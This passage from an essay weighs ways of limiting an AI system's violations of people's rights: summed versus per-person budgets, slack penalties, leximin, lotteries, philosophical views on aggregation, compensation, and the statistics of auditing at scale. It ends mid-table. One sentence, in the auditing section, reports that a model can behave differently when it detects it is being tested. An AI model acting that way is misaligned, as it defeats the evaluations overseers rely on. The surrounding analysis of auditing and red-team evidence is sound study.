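A cap of 5 cancels the per-person limits for the two people at the top, who had the most reason to want them. Their rights are again certain to be violated, as they were under the summed budget, while everyone else's risk stays at 1%.

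Boero and colleagues see the selectiveness as an advantage, and for noisy data it often is. When they fitted a curve to noisy points, a cap let the curve miss a small fraction of them, and the result was smoother and more accurate on new data. A mislabeled photograph loses nothing when a model gives up on it, but a person does. In Chamon and Ribeiro's census data, a low enough cap would have relaxed the limits of the people with the largest multipliers first, and non-white and foreign-born people were more common among them. Some caps also come in for purely technical reasons. The network that predicts multipliers in *Learning Samples Importance*, for example, has an upper bound on its output. (A linear price is only one way to charge for slack, and a price on its square would spread the slack over more people.)

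#### A capped version that still helped the rare source

The experiment in *Everywhere Learning* trained a model to predict whether a given team of AI agents would solve a given coding problem. Most of the training data came from one set of problems, MBPP, and far less came from another, HumanEval. The HumanEval cases got larger multipliers, as the theory predicts. With pointwise limits and no cap, the model gave the correct outcome a probability of at least 22% in nearly every test case (a loss below 1.5). Ordinary training left a longer tail of confident mistakes.

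The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimizes only the average loss, with a version that had pointwise limits and a cap of 1:

| Source | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (rare) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (common) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The rare source gained, even though a cap relaxes the limits of rare, hard cases first, because the comparison is with ordinary training, which gives every case a weight of 1. The capped version gives each case a weight of 1 plus its multiplier, so a hard case can count up to twice as much as an easy one. This protects hard cases more than ordinary training does, but less than unlimited multipliers could.

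The model became much less confident about cases from MBPP, the common source, but still got nearly as many right. The change therefore matters little to someone who needs only correct predictions. If the loss measured harm to people, however, a 41% increase for the majority would be serious.

Each case in this experiment is a data point that pairs a coding problem with a team of agents. Nobody's rights depended on the predictions, and nothing in the experiment corresponded to a person who appears in many cases. The experiment is good evidence that multipliers can shift a model's effort toward a neglected source, but only indirect evidence about limits for individuals.

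### Limits that training leaves broken

On paper, the per-person solution gives everyone a risk of exactly 1%. Training may never produce a model that does so. When a person's price equals the gain from violating their right, the optimizer is indifferent between every level of risk. As the price hovers around that point, x_i jumps between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.01 only because it is 1 in about 1% of rounds. Suppose the 1,000 prices hover independently and the designers stop at a random moment. The model they save will then violate about 10 people's rights with certainty, and the chance that it meets everyone's limit is about 0.004%. If they use that model for a year, the same 10 people have no protection all year. (With diminishing gains, the risk changes smoothly with the price and the swings are smaller.)

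Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) observed such swings in practice in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*. They trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and limited how much its predictions could change on average when a defendant's recorded gender or race was altered, with a separate limit for each alteration. After its accuracy had settled, the model broke each limit but one 30% to 45% of the time, and it broke at least one limit in 85% of the training rounds. The experiment had only a few limits, all on averages. With a separate limit for each of thousands of people, the model would probably break at least one in even more of the rounds.

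One remedy is to save the models from many rounds and pick one at random for each decision, which brings the averages back within the limits. Elenter and colleagues call this impractical because the number of stored models keeps growing, and because random choice makes decisions harder to explain. They prove that a more flexible model reduces the violations, and in their experiment it shrank the largest one by up to a factor of ten. The violations of the last model they trained were also always close to those of the random mixture. But their bound on the violations grows with the number of limits, so the guarantee is weaker when each person has a separate limit.

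More recent methods still have this weakness. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that its multiplier brings the long-run average cost within the limit if the multiplier grows sublinearly with the number of updates. The proof does not bound how many individual episodes break the limit or show that training converges.

### What designers need to know about each person

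A per-person limit also requires a running account for each person. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) describes one in a simulated wireless network, where each user has a budget for handovers (switches from one base station to another). During training, each user's budget has its own multiplier. The system also tracks how much of the budget each user has left. After training, a user with none left can request only the station that served them last. This hard stop keeps every run within the budget, which a multiplier alone would not do. It works because a user can always stay with the same station.

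To keep such accounts for rights violations, a system has to identify whom each action affects. In a phone network, the person affected is the user, but an AI system's answer may violate the rights of someone who doesn't use the system and may never have heard of it.

A per-person limit requires linking everything that happens to the same person. If someone has three accounts, each with its own 1% limit, that person can bear an expected 3%. The same problem arises when designers set limits per case, as in *Everywhere Learning*, and treat them as limits per person, because one person may appear in many cases.

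Finally, the system needs an estimate of each person's risk. Suppose again that it records only a tenth of the harm to 50 majority members. Their recorded risk reaches the limit of 0.01 when their true risk is 0.1, so together they bear 5 expected violations instead of 0.5. This is still fewer than under the summed budget, where all 50 faced a certain violation. Neither kind of limit restricts harm that the system does not record at all.

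Raising the penalty for violations doesn't help with such harm either. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the penalty multiplier responds to measured costs, but the policy learns from a model's predictions of cost. The paper gives a one-step example in which the predictor fails to identify an unsafe action. The measured cost stays too high and the multiplier grows without end, yet the policy remains unsafe because the predictions don't indicate which action would be safer.

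Collecting this information can itself violate people's rights. To limit disclosures about each person, an operator would need a file on each person that links their accounts, their conversations and other people's questions about them, and that file could leak. Even with the file, one person's history is usually far too short to tell whether their risk was 1% or 5%.

In some cases designers can avoid keeping linked records on each person by hiding from the system whatever distinguishes people. A summed budget then spreads the risk as evenly as 1,000 separate limits would. This works only if equal treatment means equal risk. A person whom others ask about every day faces far more risk than someone nobody asks about, and without linked records the operator would not notice the difference.

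## Dividing violations that cannot be avoided

In every example so far, the system could have met its limits by violating nobody's rights, but sometimes no policy meets every person's limit. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this problem for a forecasting model with a limit on its error at each future time step. If the limits are too strict, no version of the model may satisfy them all, and designers can hardly predict the effect of relaxing any one of them. When each limit protects a person, designers who relax one are deciding who bears a violation.

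Negative rights only forbid interference, so a system that does nothing usually respects them all. The limits become impossible to meet when someone has made the task compulsory, or when doing nothing is also dangerous. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed may endanger somebody whichever way it steers.

Suppose a hospital's AI system has to trace the source of a dangerous infection. Three patients have refused to let it use their records, so each has a limit of zero, but it cannot trace the infection without 1 unit of information from them. Patient 1's full record contains 3 units, patient 2's contains 2 and patient 3's contains 1. If u_i is the share of patient i's record that the system uses, then it needs

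3u1 + 2u2 + u3 = 1

Because the limits are zero, each u_i is also that patient's slack, the amount by which the system exceeds that patient's limit. Using a given share of a record is equally grave for all three patients.

### Three ways to charge for slack

The result depends on what the designers minimize:

| Quantity minimized | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
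| Sum of the slacks | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sum of their squares | 3/14 | 2/14 | 1/14 | 0.43 |
| Largest slack | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.50 |

Minimizing the sum of the slacks is the knapsack problem again. Patient 1's record yields the most information per unit of violation, so the system uses only that record. If the system minimizes the sum of the squared slacks instead, each further bit of slack for a patient adds more to the total than the last, and the smallest total comes from slacks in the ratio 3:2:1. Minimizing the largest slack makes all three equal.

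The total loss is 50% larger when the three patients share it equally than when patient 1 bears all of it. Patient 1 keeps an additional sixth of their record, but the other two patients, who would otherwise have lost nothing, each lose a sixth of theirs.

All three ways of charging have uses in machine learning. *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) puts a linear price on slack when training a model to label parts of images, so that training can give up on constraints that are too hard to enforce. That price also caps the multipliers, as in the previous section. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses a squared price instead, in an approach that it credits to a 2023 paper by Hounie and colleagues. The penalty is β/2 times the sum of the squared slacks. Setting its derivative equal to the multiplier gives

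u_i = λ_i / β

so every limit with a positive multiplier gets some slack, and the limit with the highest multiplier gets the most.

This happens even when the system could meet every limit, because under a squared penalty the first bit of slack adds almost no penalty. In the running example with 1,000 people and per-person limits of 1%, the multipliers are 1, 3 and 9. With β = 100, the system raises the risk to 2% for each majority member, 4% for each of the eighteen and 10% for each of the two at the top. The expected number of violations roughly doubles, from 10 to 20.5. A linear penalty of 100 would have left every limit intact, because the gain from a violation is never more than 9.

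Designers who want a squared penalty to apply only when the limits cannot all be met can split the problem in two. They first ignore the reward and find the relaxation of the limits that makes them achievable with the smallest squared penalty. They then let the system pursue the reward within the relaxed limits.

### The largest burden, then the next

Minimizing the largest burden can leave everybody else unprotected. Suppose a system affects 1,000 people and cannot get one person's risk of a violation below 50%. It can raise the other 999 people's risks to 50% without changing the largest risk, and it will do so if violations increase its reward. The expected number of violations would then be 500.

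Leximin avoids this. For a predictor that serves several groups, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) defines leximin as maximizing the smallest improvement any group receives, then maximizing the second smallest among the predictors that tie, and so on. For burdens, the system minimizes the largest, then the second largest, and so on. If the burdens are slacks, leximin holds the other 999 people to their original limits.

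Because its order is strict, leximin can greatly increase the total number of violations. To lower one person's risk from 50% to 49%, it would raise the other 999 people's risks from zero to 48%, and expected violations would rise from 0.5 to 480. The comparison stops at the first difference, here between 50% and 49%, so the increases for the other 999 people don't affect it.

Designers also have to choose how to measure the burdens they compare. *Maximin Relative Improvement* applies leximin to improvements relative to what each group could have had, but notes that a different idea of fairness would call for a different quantity. Suppose someone hiding from a violent ex-partner has a limit of 0.1%, another person has a limit of 1%, and the system exceeds both by one percentage point. Their slacks are equal, but the first person faces 11 times their permitted risk and the second faces twice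 theirs.

A priority order can mix these rules. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a planner has a ranked list of objectives. It might first minimize the worst cost at any single step, keep the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best result, and then choose the ones that minimize the total cost. For rights, designers could put the largest slack first, the total slack second and the reward last. Optimizing a lower objective can worsen a higher one by the full tolerance. If the largest slack in the hospital example may rise by 0.01, minimizing the total gives slacks of about 0.18, 0.18 and 0.12. The total falls from 0.50 to 0.47, mostly to patient 3's benefit.

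Ranking people instead of objectives gives harsher results. If the hospital protects patient 1 first and patient 2 second, the system uses all of patient 3's record. The total violation is then three times the minimum.

### Lotteries and rotation

Many violations do not divide into shares. Suppose three households have an equal right to electricity, but every month a shortage forces the system that runs the grid to cut one of them off. Each household's risk may be at most 40% a month. Any fixed choice breaks this limit, because one household faces a 100% risk. If the system draws lots, each household faces a 33% risk and all three limits hold. A mixture of policies has met limits that none of the policies meets singly. (Rectifying each policy's excess before averaging, as with the group limits, would rule this mixture out.)

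The draw gives every household the same risk but not the same outcome, since the household that loses has no electricity. Over a year of monthly draws, each household can expect four cuts, but there is a 20% chance that one of them will have seven or more. Rotation gives each household exactly four. A single draw for the whole year also gives each household an expected four cuts, but one household will have all twelve.

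Rotation works well for power cuts, since a household recovers between cuts. It works badly when the first violation does most of the damage. If the system has to disclose something about one of three people each month, rotation exposes the secrets of all three people rather than just one.

### Whether violations add up

Designers choosing among these rules have to decide whether violations of different people's rights add up to something worth minimizing. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize total violations, weighted by their gravity, instead of maximizing happiness. Someone with this goal would punish an innocent person to stop an angry mob from killing several others. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints on action, which forbid a person to violate a right even when doing so would prevent more violations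 by others.

In the hospital example, a utilitarian of rights would take a third of patient 1's record if the only rule is to do the job with the least violation. Under side constraints, the system would use no records, and the infection would go untraced. People might die as a result, but on the conception of rights that Nozick discusses, failing to give people what they need does not violate their rights. He leaves open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

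His main argument is that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain for their own later benefit, but when one person suffers for the sake of others, no larger social being both suffers and benefits. John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism. An individual can reasonably balance their own gains against their own losses, but utilitarians extend this method to a whole society as if all its members were one person, which Rawls thought failed to take the distinction between persons seriously. A summed budget treats violations the same way utilitarians treat losses.

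*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may be a reason to give rights a lot of weight, but not to make them absolute.

Separateness also gives no clear support to equal sharing. Suppose 300 hospitals face the same problem with different patients, the system either uses a whole record or leaves it alone, and the hospitals need an average of only 1 unit of information each. Minimizing total violations produces 100 victims, all in patient 1's position. Giving everyone an equal risk produces 150 victims, 50 in each position. Equal risk spares 50 people but makes victims of 100 others, each of whom is also a separate person with only one life. People can therefore favor minimizing the total because it leaves 50 fewer victims, without believing in a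 social being that suffers the sum.

They can also appeal to self-interest. Anyone who did not know which patient they would be would have a one-in-three chance of being patient 1. Their expected violation would be 1/9 under the sum rule and 1/6 under equal sharing, so everyone would choose the sum rule. This argument is persuasive when positions vary from case to case, but it gives no self-interested reason to accept the sum rule to people who know they will always be in patient 1's position, like the minority members at the top of the ranking in the running example.

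#### Taurek and Broome on numbers

In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor discusses a case in which five people each need a fifth of a drug to survive, and David needs all of it. John Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves, so he saw no reason to save the five merely because there are more of them. He would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance, which he thought showed equal concern for each person.

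If the system had to violate either David's right or the rights of the five, flipping a coin would produce three victims on average, compared with one if it always spared the five. Lawlor thinks that numbers matter, but rejects the assumption that one has to choose between counting them and valuing equal chances. A weighted lottery is one possible compromise. If the system spares the five with probability 5/6, the average is about 1.7 victims, and David has a 1/6 chance of being spared.

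Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees with Taurek that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but he would still save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs the unfairness to the one. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When a good cannot be divided, a lottery gives each person a chance of receiving it, which partly substitutes for satisfying their claim.

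On Broome's account, fairness is purely relative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, however small, and infers that giving nobody anything would also be fair. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to violate all three patients' rights completely. Fairness in this sense can help designers decide how to divide unavoidable violations, but they need another reason to keep the number of violations low.

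### Judging a risk before or after the event

Thomas Scanlon's contractualism also avoids adding up harms. Under it, an action is right if it can be justified to every person, which means comparing individuals' complaints one by one and minimizing the strongest. No number of mild headaches then outweighs one death. This is close to minimizing the largest burden when the burdens are certain. When they are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the person's prospects beforehand or by what someone ends up suffering.

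Johann Frick defends judging by prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg permanently paralyzed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 children whose names are known die |

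Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to the same expected number of deaths, but Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. He asks what would be best for a single child, Ann. If full health has a value of 10, death 0 and life with a paralyzed leg 8, then Ann's expected value is 9.99 with vaccine 2 and 8 with vaccine 1. The same calculation applies to every child, so doctors who choose vaccine 2 can tell each of them, including those who later die, that the choice was in that child's interest. Under vaccine 3, they could not say this to the 1,000 children who are certain to die.

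This is the clearest argument for preferring per-person limits to a summed budget with the same total. The summed budget puts the two people at the top of the running example in the doomed children's position, whereas per-person limits give everyone the same small risk. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because the children benefit from the vaccine that endangers them, while the people in the running example may gain nothing from the system's extra reward.

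#### Objections to both views

Rüger replies that prospects depend too much on who knows what. In one of his cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the reinforced boxes, the glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will permanently disfigure the hostages inside and lower each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Someone has to choose between these two options, or the villain will kill everyone.

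If the boxes are transparent and Zeta is in the ordinary one, contractualists choose to save Zeta's life. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Everyone's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so judging by each hostage's prospects favors letting one person die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable.

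Aggregation enters when nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then the total divided by 26, so ranking options by each person's prospects is the same as ranking them by the sum. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, raises a similar difficulty about repeated risks. It seems wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to expose one person to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. But anyone who does this often enough will probably kill someone for the sake of curing headaches.

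Designers of an AI system could recreate the opaque boxes by hiding people's identities from the system, then defend the resulting violations as risks that were equal beforehand. Frick gives this defense some support, since he would allow a vaccine that is bound to fail for certain children if identifying them would be unreasonably expensive. The defense is much stronger when nobody can find out who will suffer, and it fails if the system could find out by quickly searching its records.

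Judging by what happens afterwards avoids the problem with the boxes, but it could prohibit ordinary activities. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be severely injured. Each victim's complaint will be stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to give up flying, which implies that air travel is wrong.

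Fried (2012) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists generally face this dilemma. Many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and the others would prohibit all action if applied to everyday conduct, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk.

### Is a limit above zero a side constraint?

A per-person limit of 1% looks like a side constraint, because no gain to anyone else justifies exceeding it. But below the limit, the system violates the person's right whenever doing so increases the reward. Nozick describes a tool lent on condition that the borrower observes some restriction unless the gain from ignoring it exceeds a certain amount. The object is still a tool, even with respect to that restriction. A person protected by a finite multiplier is in the same position, since the system may use them whenever the gain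 exceeds the penalty set by the multiplier.

Whether the 1% is only a risk, of the kind everyone imposes on others, depends on where it comes from. If every useful way of answering a question has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the limit covers a side effect of answering. But a system can also draw a random number and deliberately disclose a secret if the number falls below 0.01. The 1% is then only the probability of drawing such a number, and the violation is certain at the moment of disclosure. The system in the running example can use its allowance this way.

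For risks that are true side effects, Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's right can be and still count as a violation. He considers a fixed threshold of expected harm, but many defenders of natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates a right. If the threshold is therefore the loss of a penny, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, then an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches it. Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled place to draw the line, and he thinks there is no satisfactory alternative either.

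An infinite penalty for violations does not solve the problem. If every plan carries some risk of a violation, every plan scores minus infinity, so the scores cannot be used to choose between them. Nozick also calls such a penalty a "gimmicky" way of turning a constraint into a goal.

A per-person limit above zero is therefore usually a fairer budget. It stops the system from adding one person's allowance to another's, which answers part of the objection from separateness, but it does not make anyone inviolable. A rule closer to a side constraint would forbid all deliberate violations and apply a small threshold only to the side effects of otherwise permissible actions. Bajgar and Horenovsky's threshold for each plan could be applied to the side effects, although they measure expected penalties without separating deliberate violations from accidental ones.

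### The harm ratio

Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, in *Harm Ratio*, propose a fairness test for decisions that affect everyone at once. They ask how much better off one person could be if the decision did not have to accommodate one other person. A common fairness test for dividing goods, whether anybody would rather have someone else's share, makes no sense for a public decision because everyone gets the same outcome.

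An outcome has a harm ratio of 1 if no alternative more than doubles one person's utility while making at most one other person worse off. The factor of 2 comes from dividing goods. If one person values another's share more than their own, adding that share to their own would more than double their utility (assuming that the values of goods add up). The test compares each person's utility only with their own utility under the alternatives, so it doesn't require comparing utilities between people.

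It can be applied to violations by treating a person's utility as the probability that the system respects their right. If the grid system always cuts off the same household, that household has a utility of 0. Moving the cut to one of the others would raise this to 1 and harm only one household, so the complaint is as strong as possible. With a lottery, each household has a utility of 2/3. Full protection would raise this by only half, to 1, so nobody has a complaint.

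Ebadian and colleagues prove that maximizing the geometric mean of people's utilities always achieves a ratio of 1 if the set of possible utilities meets two mild mathematical conditions. The hospital example meets both if each patient's utility is the share of their record that the system leaves alone. The geometric mean is then highest when the system takes a third of patient 1's record and nothing from the others, which also minimizes total violation. The test rules out sacrificing someone completely but allows burdening the same person again and again. Anyone whose risk is below 50% can never have a complaint, because full protection cannot double their utility, so the test is far too weak for limits around 1%.

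### Compensation

When dividing a violation among several people would increase the total, money can sometimes spread the burden instead. The hospital could take a third of patient 1's record, which would keep the total violation to the minimum but place all of it on patient 1. It could then have everyone whom the tracing protects contribute to a payment to patient 1.

Nozick describes three ways to treat an action that risks violating a right:

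1. Prohibit it.
2. Permit it if those whose rights it actually violates receive compensation.
3. Permit it if everyone who bears the risk receives compensation.

He thinks the third may be the fairest, though it is enormously cumbersome. The second is much easier to run. Nozick notes that people can turn the third into the second by pooling their payments as insurance. In Endörfer's example, if $1 million would compensate for a severe injury, each of the ten million people under the flight paths would receive $1. Pooled, the payments come to $10 million, enough to compensate ten victims in full.

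If people do not pool their payments, a victim is left with $1. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. If we judge by prospects beforehand, Jeb's complaint concerns a one-in-a-million risk, and discounting his injury by that probability also discounts his compensation. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that people like Jeb should be compensated for the harm they actually suffer. Judging by outcomes supports full compensation, and this approach prohibits less once victims are compensated, because compensation weakens their complaints.

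Compensation has serious limits as a remedy for rights violations. Money cannot make up for death, although Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to any payment due after their death. An operator that must pay for each violation will still violate rights whenever it gains more than it pays. The payment works like a multiplier in cash, so the operator protects last the people whose rights it gains most by violating.

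Spreading violations thinly can also leave the victims without a practical remedy. Nozick observes that if a polluter imposes a cost of 20 cents on every person in the United States, nobody loses enough to make suing worthwhile, even though the total cost is very large. He suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected and distribute the proceeds. This would help with small violations that people know about, but someone whose secret an AI system has disclosed may never find out and so never make a claim.

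## What changes as the population grows

The running example has 1,000 people, but the most widely used AI systems serve more than a billion. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and reported 1.2 billion in September. The meaning of a limit at that size depends on whether designers hold the total, the average or each person's risk constant.

### Three limits at three sizes

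The middle columns show how many expected violations each limit allows:

| Limit | 1,000 people | 1 million people | 1.2 billion people | Highest risk for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Total of 1% of the population | 10 | 10,000 | 12 million | 100% |
| 1% for each person | 10 | 10,000 | 12 million | 1% |

Under a fixed total of ten expected violations, the average risk falls as the population grows. Among 1.2 billion people it is one in 120 million, but ten people can still face a certain violation. The system also has more people to choose those ten from, so it gains more from each violation. Suppose the share of people whose violation would gain the system more than t is e^(−t), which makes the average gain 1. The tenth-highest gain is then about ln(N/10), which is 4.6 among 1,000 people, 11.5 among a million and 18.6 among 1.2 billion.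 One more violation would gain the system roughly the same amount, so the incentive to raise the total grows with the population.

A fixed limit on total violations can also become impossible to meet. If everyone faces an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk of a violation, the expected number among 1.2 billion people is 1,200. A limit of 10 can then be met only in populations of up to 10 million.

If the summed limit is 1% of the population, OpenAI's growth from 900 million to 1.2 billion users would have raised it from 9 million violations to 12 million. At any population size, the system can stay within this limit while violating the rights of everyone in a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. For a group of 0.9%, this means 9 victims among 1,000 people and 10.8 million among 1.2 billion.

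Only the per-person limit gives each individual the same protection at every population size, although it still allows 12 million expected violations. Designers who also want to limit the total can combine a 1% limit for each person with a fixed limit of 10 expected violations overall. The system then has to spread those 10 over at least 1,000 people.

### Tail and group limits protect individuals less

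A tail limit caps the average risk of the worst-treated share α of the population at d. That share contains αN people, and one of them can bear the whole allowance, so the highest possible risk for one person is

αN × d, up to a maximum of 1

With α at 2% and d at 1%, one person's risk of a violation can be as high as 20% in a population of 1,000 and 100% in a population of 5,000. Above 5,000, the number of people who can be certain to suffer a violation grows with the population, to 200 among a million people and 240,000 among 1.2 billion.

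The system will still use this freedom only on people with unusually high gains. The threshold, about 55 in the running example, is roughly the average gain divided by α, so it hardly depends on the size of the population. But a larger population will usually contain more people above the threshold, and the system can now violate each of these people's rights with certainty instead of with a probability of 20%.

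The smallest group that the tail limit protects grows too, from 20 people among 1,000 to 24 million among 1.2 billion. To keep protecting every group of 20, designers have to define the tail as a fixed number of people instead of a fixed share of the population. One person's risk then stays at or below 20%, but the tail includes only one in every 60 million people, so a few bad estimates can determine whether the system appears to meet the limit.

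Limits for listed groups weaken in the same way. If the minority remains 2% of the population and its average risk may be at most 1%, one member's risk of a violation can be as high as 20% when the minority has 20 members and 100% when it has 100.

### How much evidence a limit needs

Suppose an auditor checks n independent cases and finds no violations. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%, so the upper limit on the rate is

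1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. A common approximation, the rule of three, is 3/n. The auditor needs 299 cases without a violation to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 for the 1% limit in tests of AI models.

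For an average limit, the auditor can draw 299 people at random and observe each once, however large the population is. A per-person limit requires 299 observations of every person, which takes almost 25 years if the limit covers one month.

Even then, the auditor cannot claim that everyone is within the limit. If all 1,000 people's risks were just above 1%, about 50 of them would still have a clean record by luck. For a statement that holds for everyone at once with 95% confidence, the auditor has to divide the 5% chance of error among the N people, and needs about

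ln(N / 0.05) / 0.01

observations of each person.

| People | Average limit | Each person separately | Everyone jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 in total | 299 each, 299,000 in total | 990 each, 990,000 in total |
| 1 million | 299 in total | 299 each, 299 million in total | 1,680 each, 1.7 billion in total |
| 1.2 billion | 299 in total | 299 each, 359 billion in total | 2,390 each, 2.9 trillion in total |

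The number per person grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of N. Most of the expense comes from having to observe everyone.

A better statistical method would not help much. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study the highest rate that could remain among categories that have not yet appeared in a sample, such as species that ecologists have not yet found. They prove that no method valid for all possible rates can, in general, improve on a bound of order ln(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen categories and α here is the allowed chance of error. They also find better bounds for samples in which many categories have already appeared. If each category is one person's violations, a category appears only when the auditor sees that person's right violated, so these bounds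 do not help when the auditor has seen no violations.

Requiring a clean record also makes the test very hard to pass. A system would need a risk of about one in 19 million per person, almost 200,000 times lower than the limit, to have a 95% chance of producing no violations in 990,000 observations. The system in the running example uses its full 1% allowance, so it would fail almost immediately. To confirm that a system operates just below its limit, the auditor has to accept some violations in the sample and collect even more data.

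#### What a random test misses

If the system violates the rights of 20 people in a population of a million, 299 random observations have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random evaluation rarely detects harms to small subgroups, and recommends adaptively directing tests toward different populations and rare situations.

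Directed tests can also provide more evidence per test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, which uses invented success rates, an attempt to elicit a harmful response succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If ordinary prompts produce harmful responses 0.1% of the time with the unsafe model and 0.05% of the time with the safe one, an evaluator would need about 4,400 of these prompts with no harmful responses to get the same evidence. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

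An auditor of a system with a summed budget could try to extract the secrets that the system gains most by disclosing. This would use 299 tests much better than a random sample of people would, but the auditor would need to know whose secrets those are. All these numbers also assume that the tests resemble real use, and Kaur notes that a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

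### Pooling similar people

Nobody will observe each of 1.2 billion people thousands of times, so designers have to draw conclusions about some people from evidence about others. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why this requires assumptions. The paper covers methods that give a range for each prediction, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital. Without assuming anything about how the data are distributed, such a method can guarantee that its ranges are right for 95% of people on average, but it cannot give an exact guarantee of this kind for a given individual.

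The simplest assumption is that everyone in a pool has the same risk. Under that assumption, an auditor who divides 1,000 people into ten pools of 100 can check each pool separately with 299 observations per pool, or 2,990 in total, instead of the 299,000 needed to check each person. A joint statement about all ten pools takes about 530 observations per pool, or 5,300 in total. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar practice in drug safety, where specialists apply the rule of three to age and gender subgroups.

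If the members of a pool do not have similar risks, an auditor who checks only the pool's average risk has verified a per-group limit, not a per-person one. For example, a pool of 100 people has an average risk of 0.5% if one member has a risk of 50% and the others have none.

Statisticians can also pool partially by moving each subgroup's estimate toward the overall average, with the largest adjustments for subgroups with the least data. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) discusses the assumption behind this for clinical trials, which is that the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning nothing known in advance gives a reason to expect a different effect in any particular one. This assumption is often reasonable for the levels of one variable, such as several regions, but it is much stronger when a model pools across variables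 as different as sex and region.

In the running example, an optimizer with a summed budget chooses victims by how much it gains from violating their rights, so people are no longer exchangeable. A partially pooled estimate would then pull the estimated risk for the two people with the highest gains toward everyone else's low risk, even though their actual risk is 100%. Designers can reduce this problem by pooling people with similar gains. The multipliers from per-person limits can help identify these groups, because violating the rights of people with similar multipliers yields about the same gain.

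Pooling also saves data when a system has to learn how to treat people. *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) considers k players, each with a different classification task. Learning the tasks separately can take k times as much data as learning one. If a single classifier works well for all of them, joint learning needs only about ln k times as much, apart from a constant factor. For 1,000 players, that is a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) proves that this logarithmic factor is unavoidable unless k is extremely large compared with the complexity of the classifiers. These savings depend on one classifier working well for everyone, and it may not work well for a person with unusual needs.

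### The price of fair division

Dividing benefits fairly can reduce their total, and the largest possible loss grows with the number of people. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) measures this loss as a share of the highest achievable total utility, for two kinds of fairness. Max-min fairness is leximin again, which puts the worst-off person first. Proportional fairness maximizes the product of everyone's utilities, so a 10% gain for one person roughly balances a 10% loss for another.

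If each of n people could reach the same maximum utility when the decision served only them, the price is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, show that the proportional bound is exact only when n is a perfect square, and derive the exact worst case for other values:

| People | Proportional, original bound | Proportional, exact worst case | Max-min |
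|---|---|---|---|
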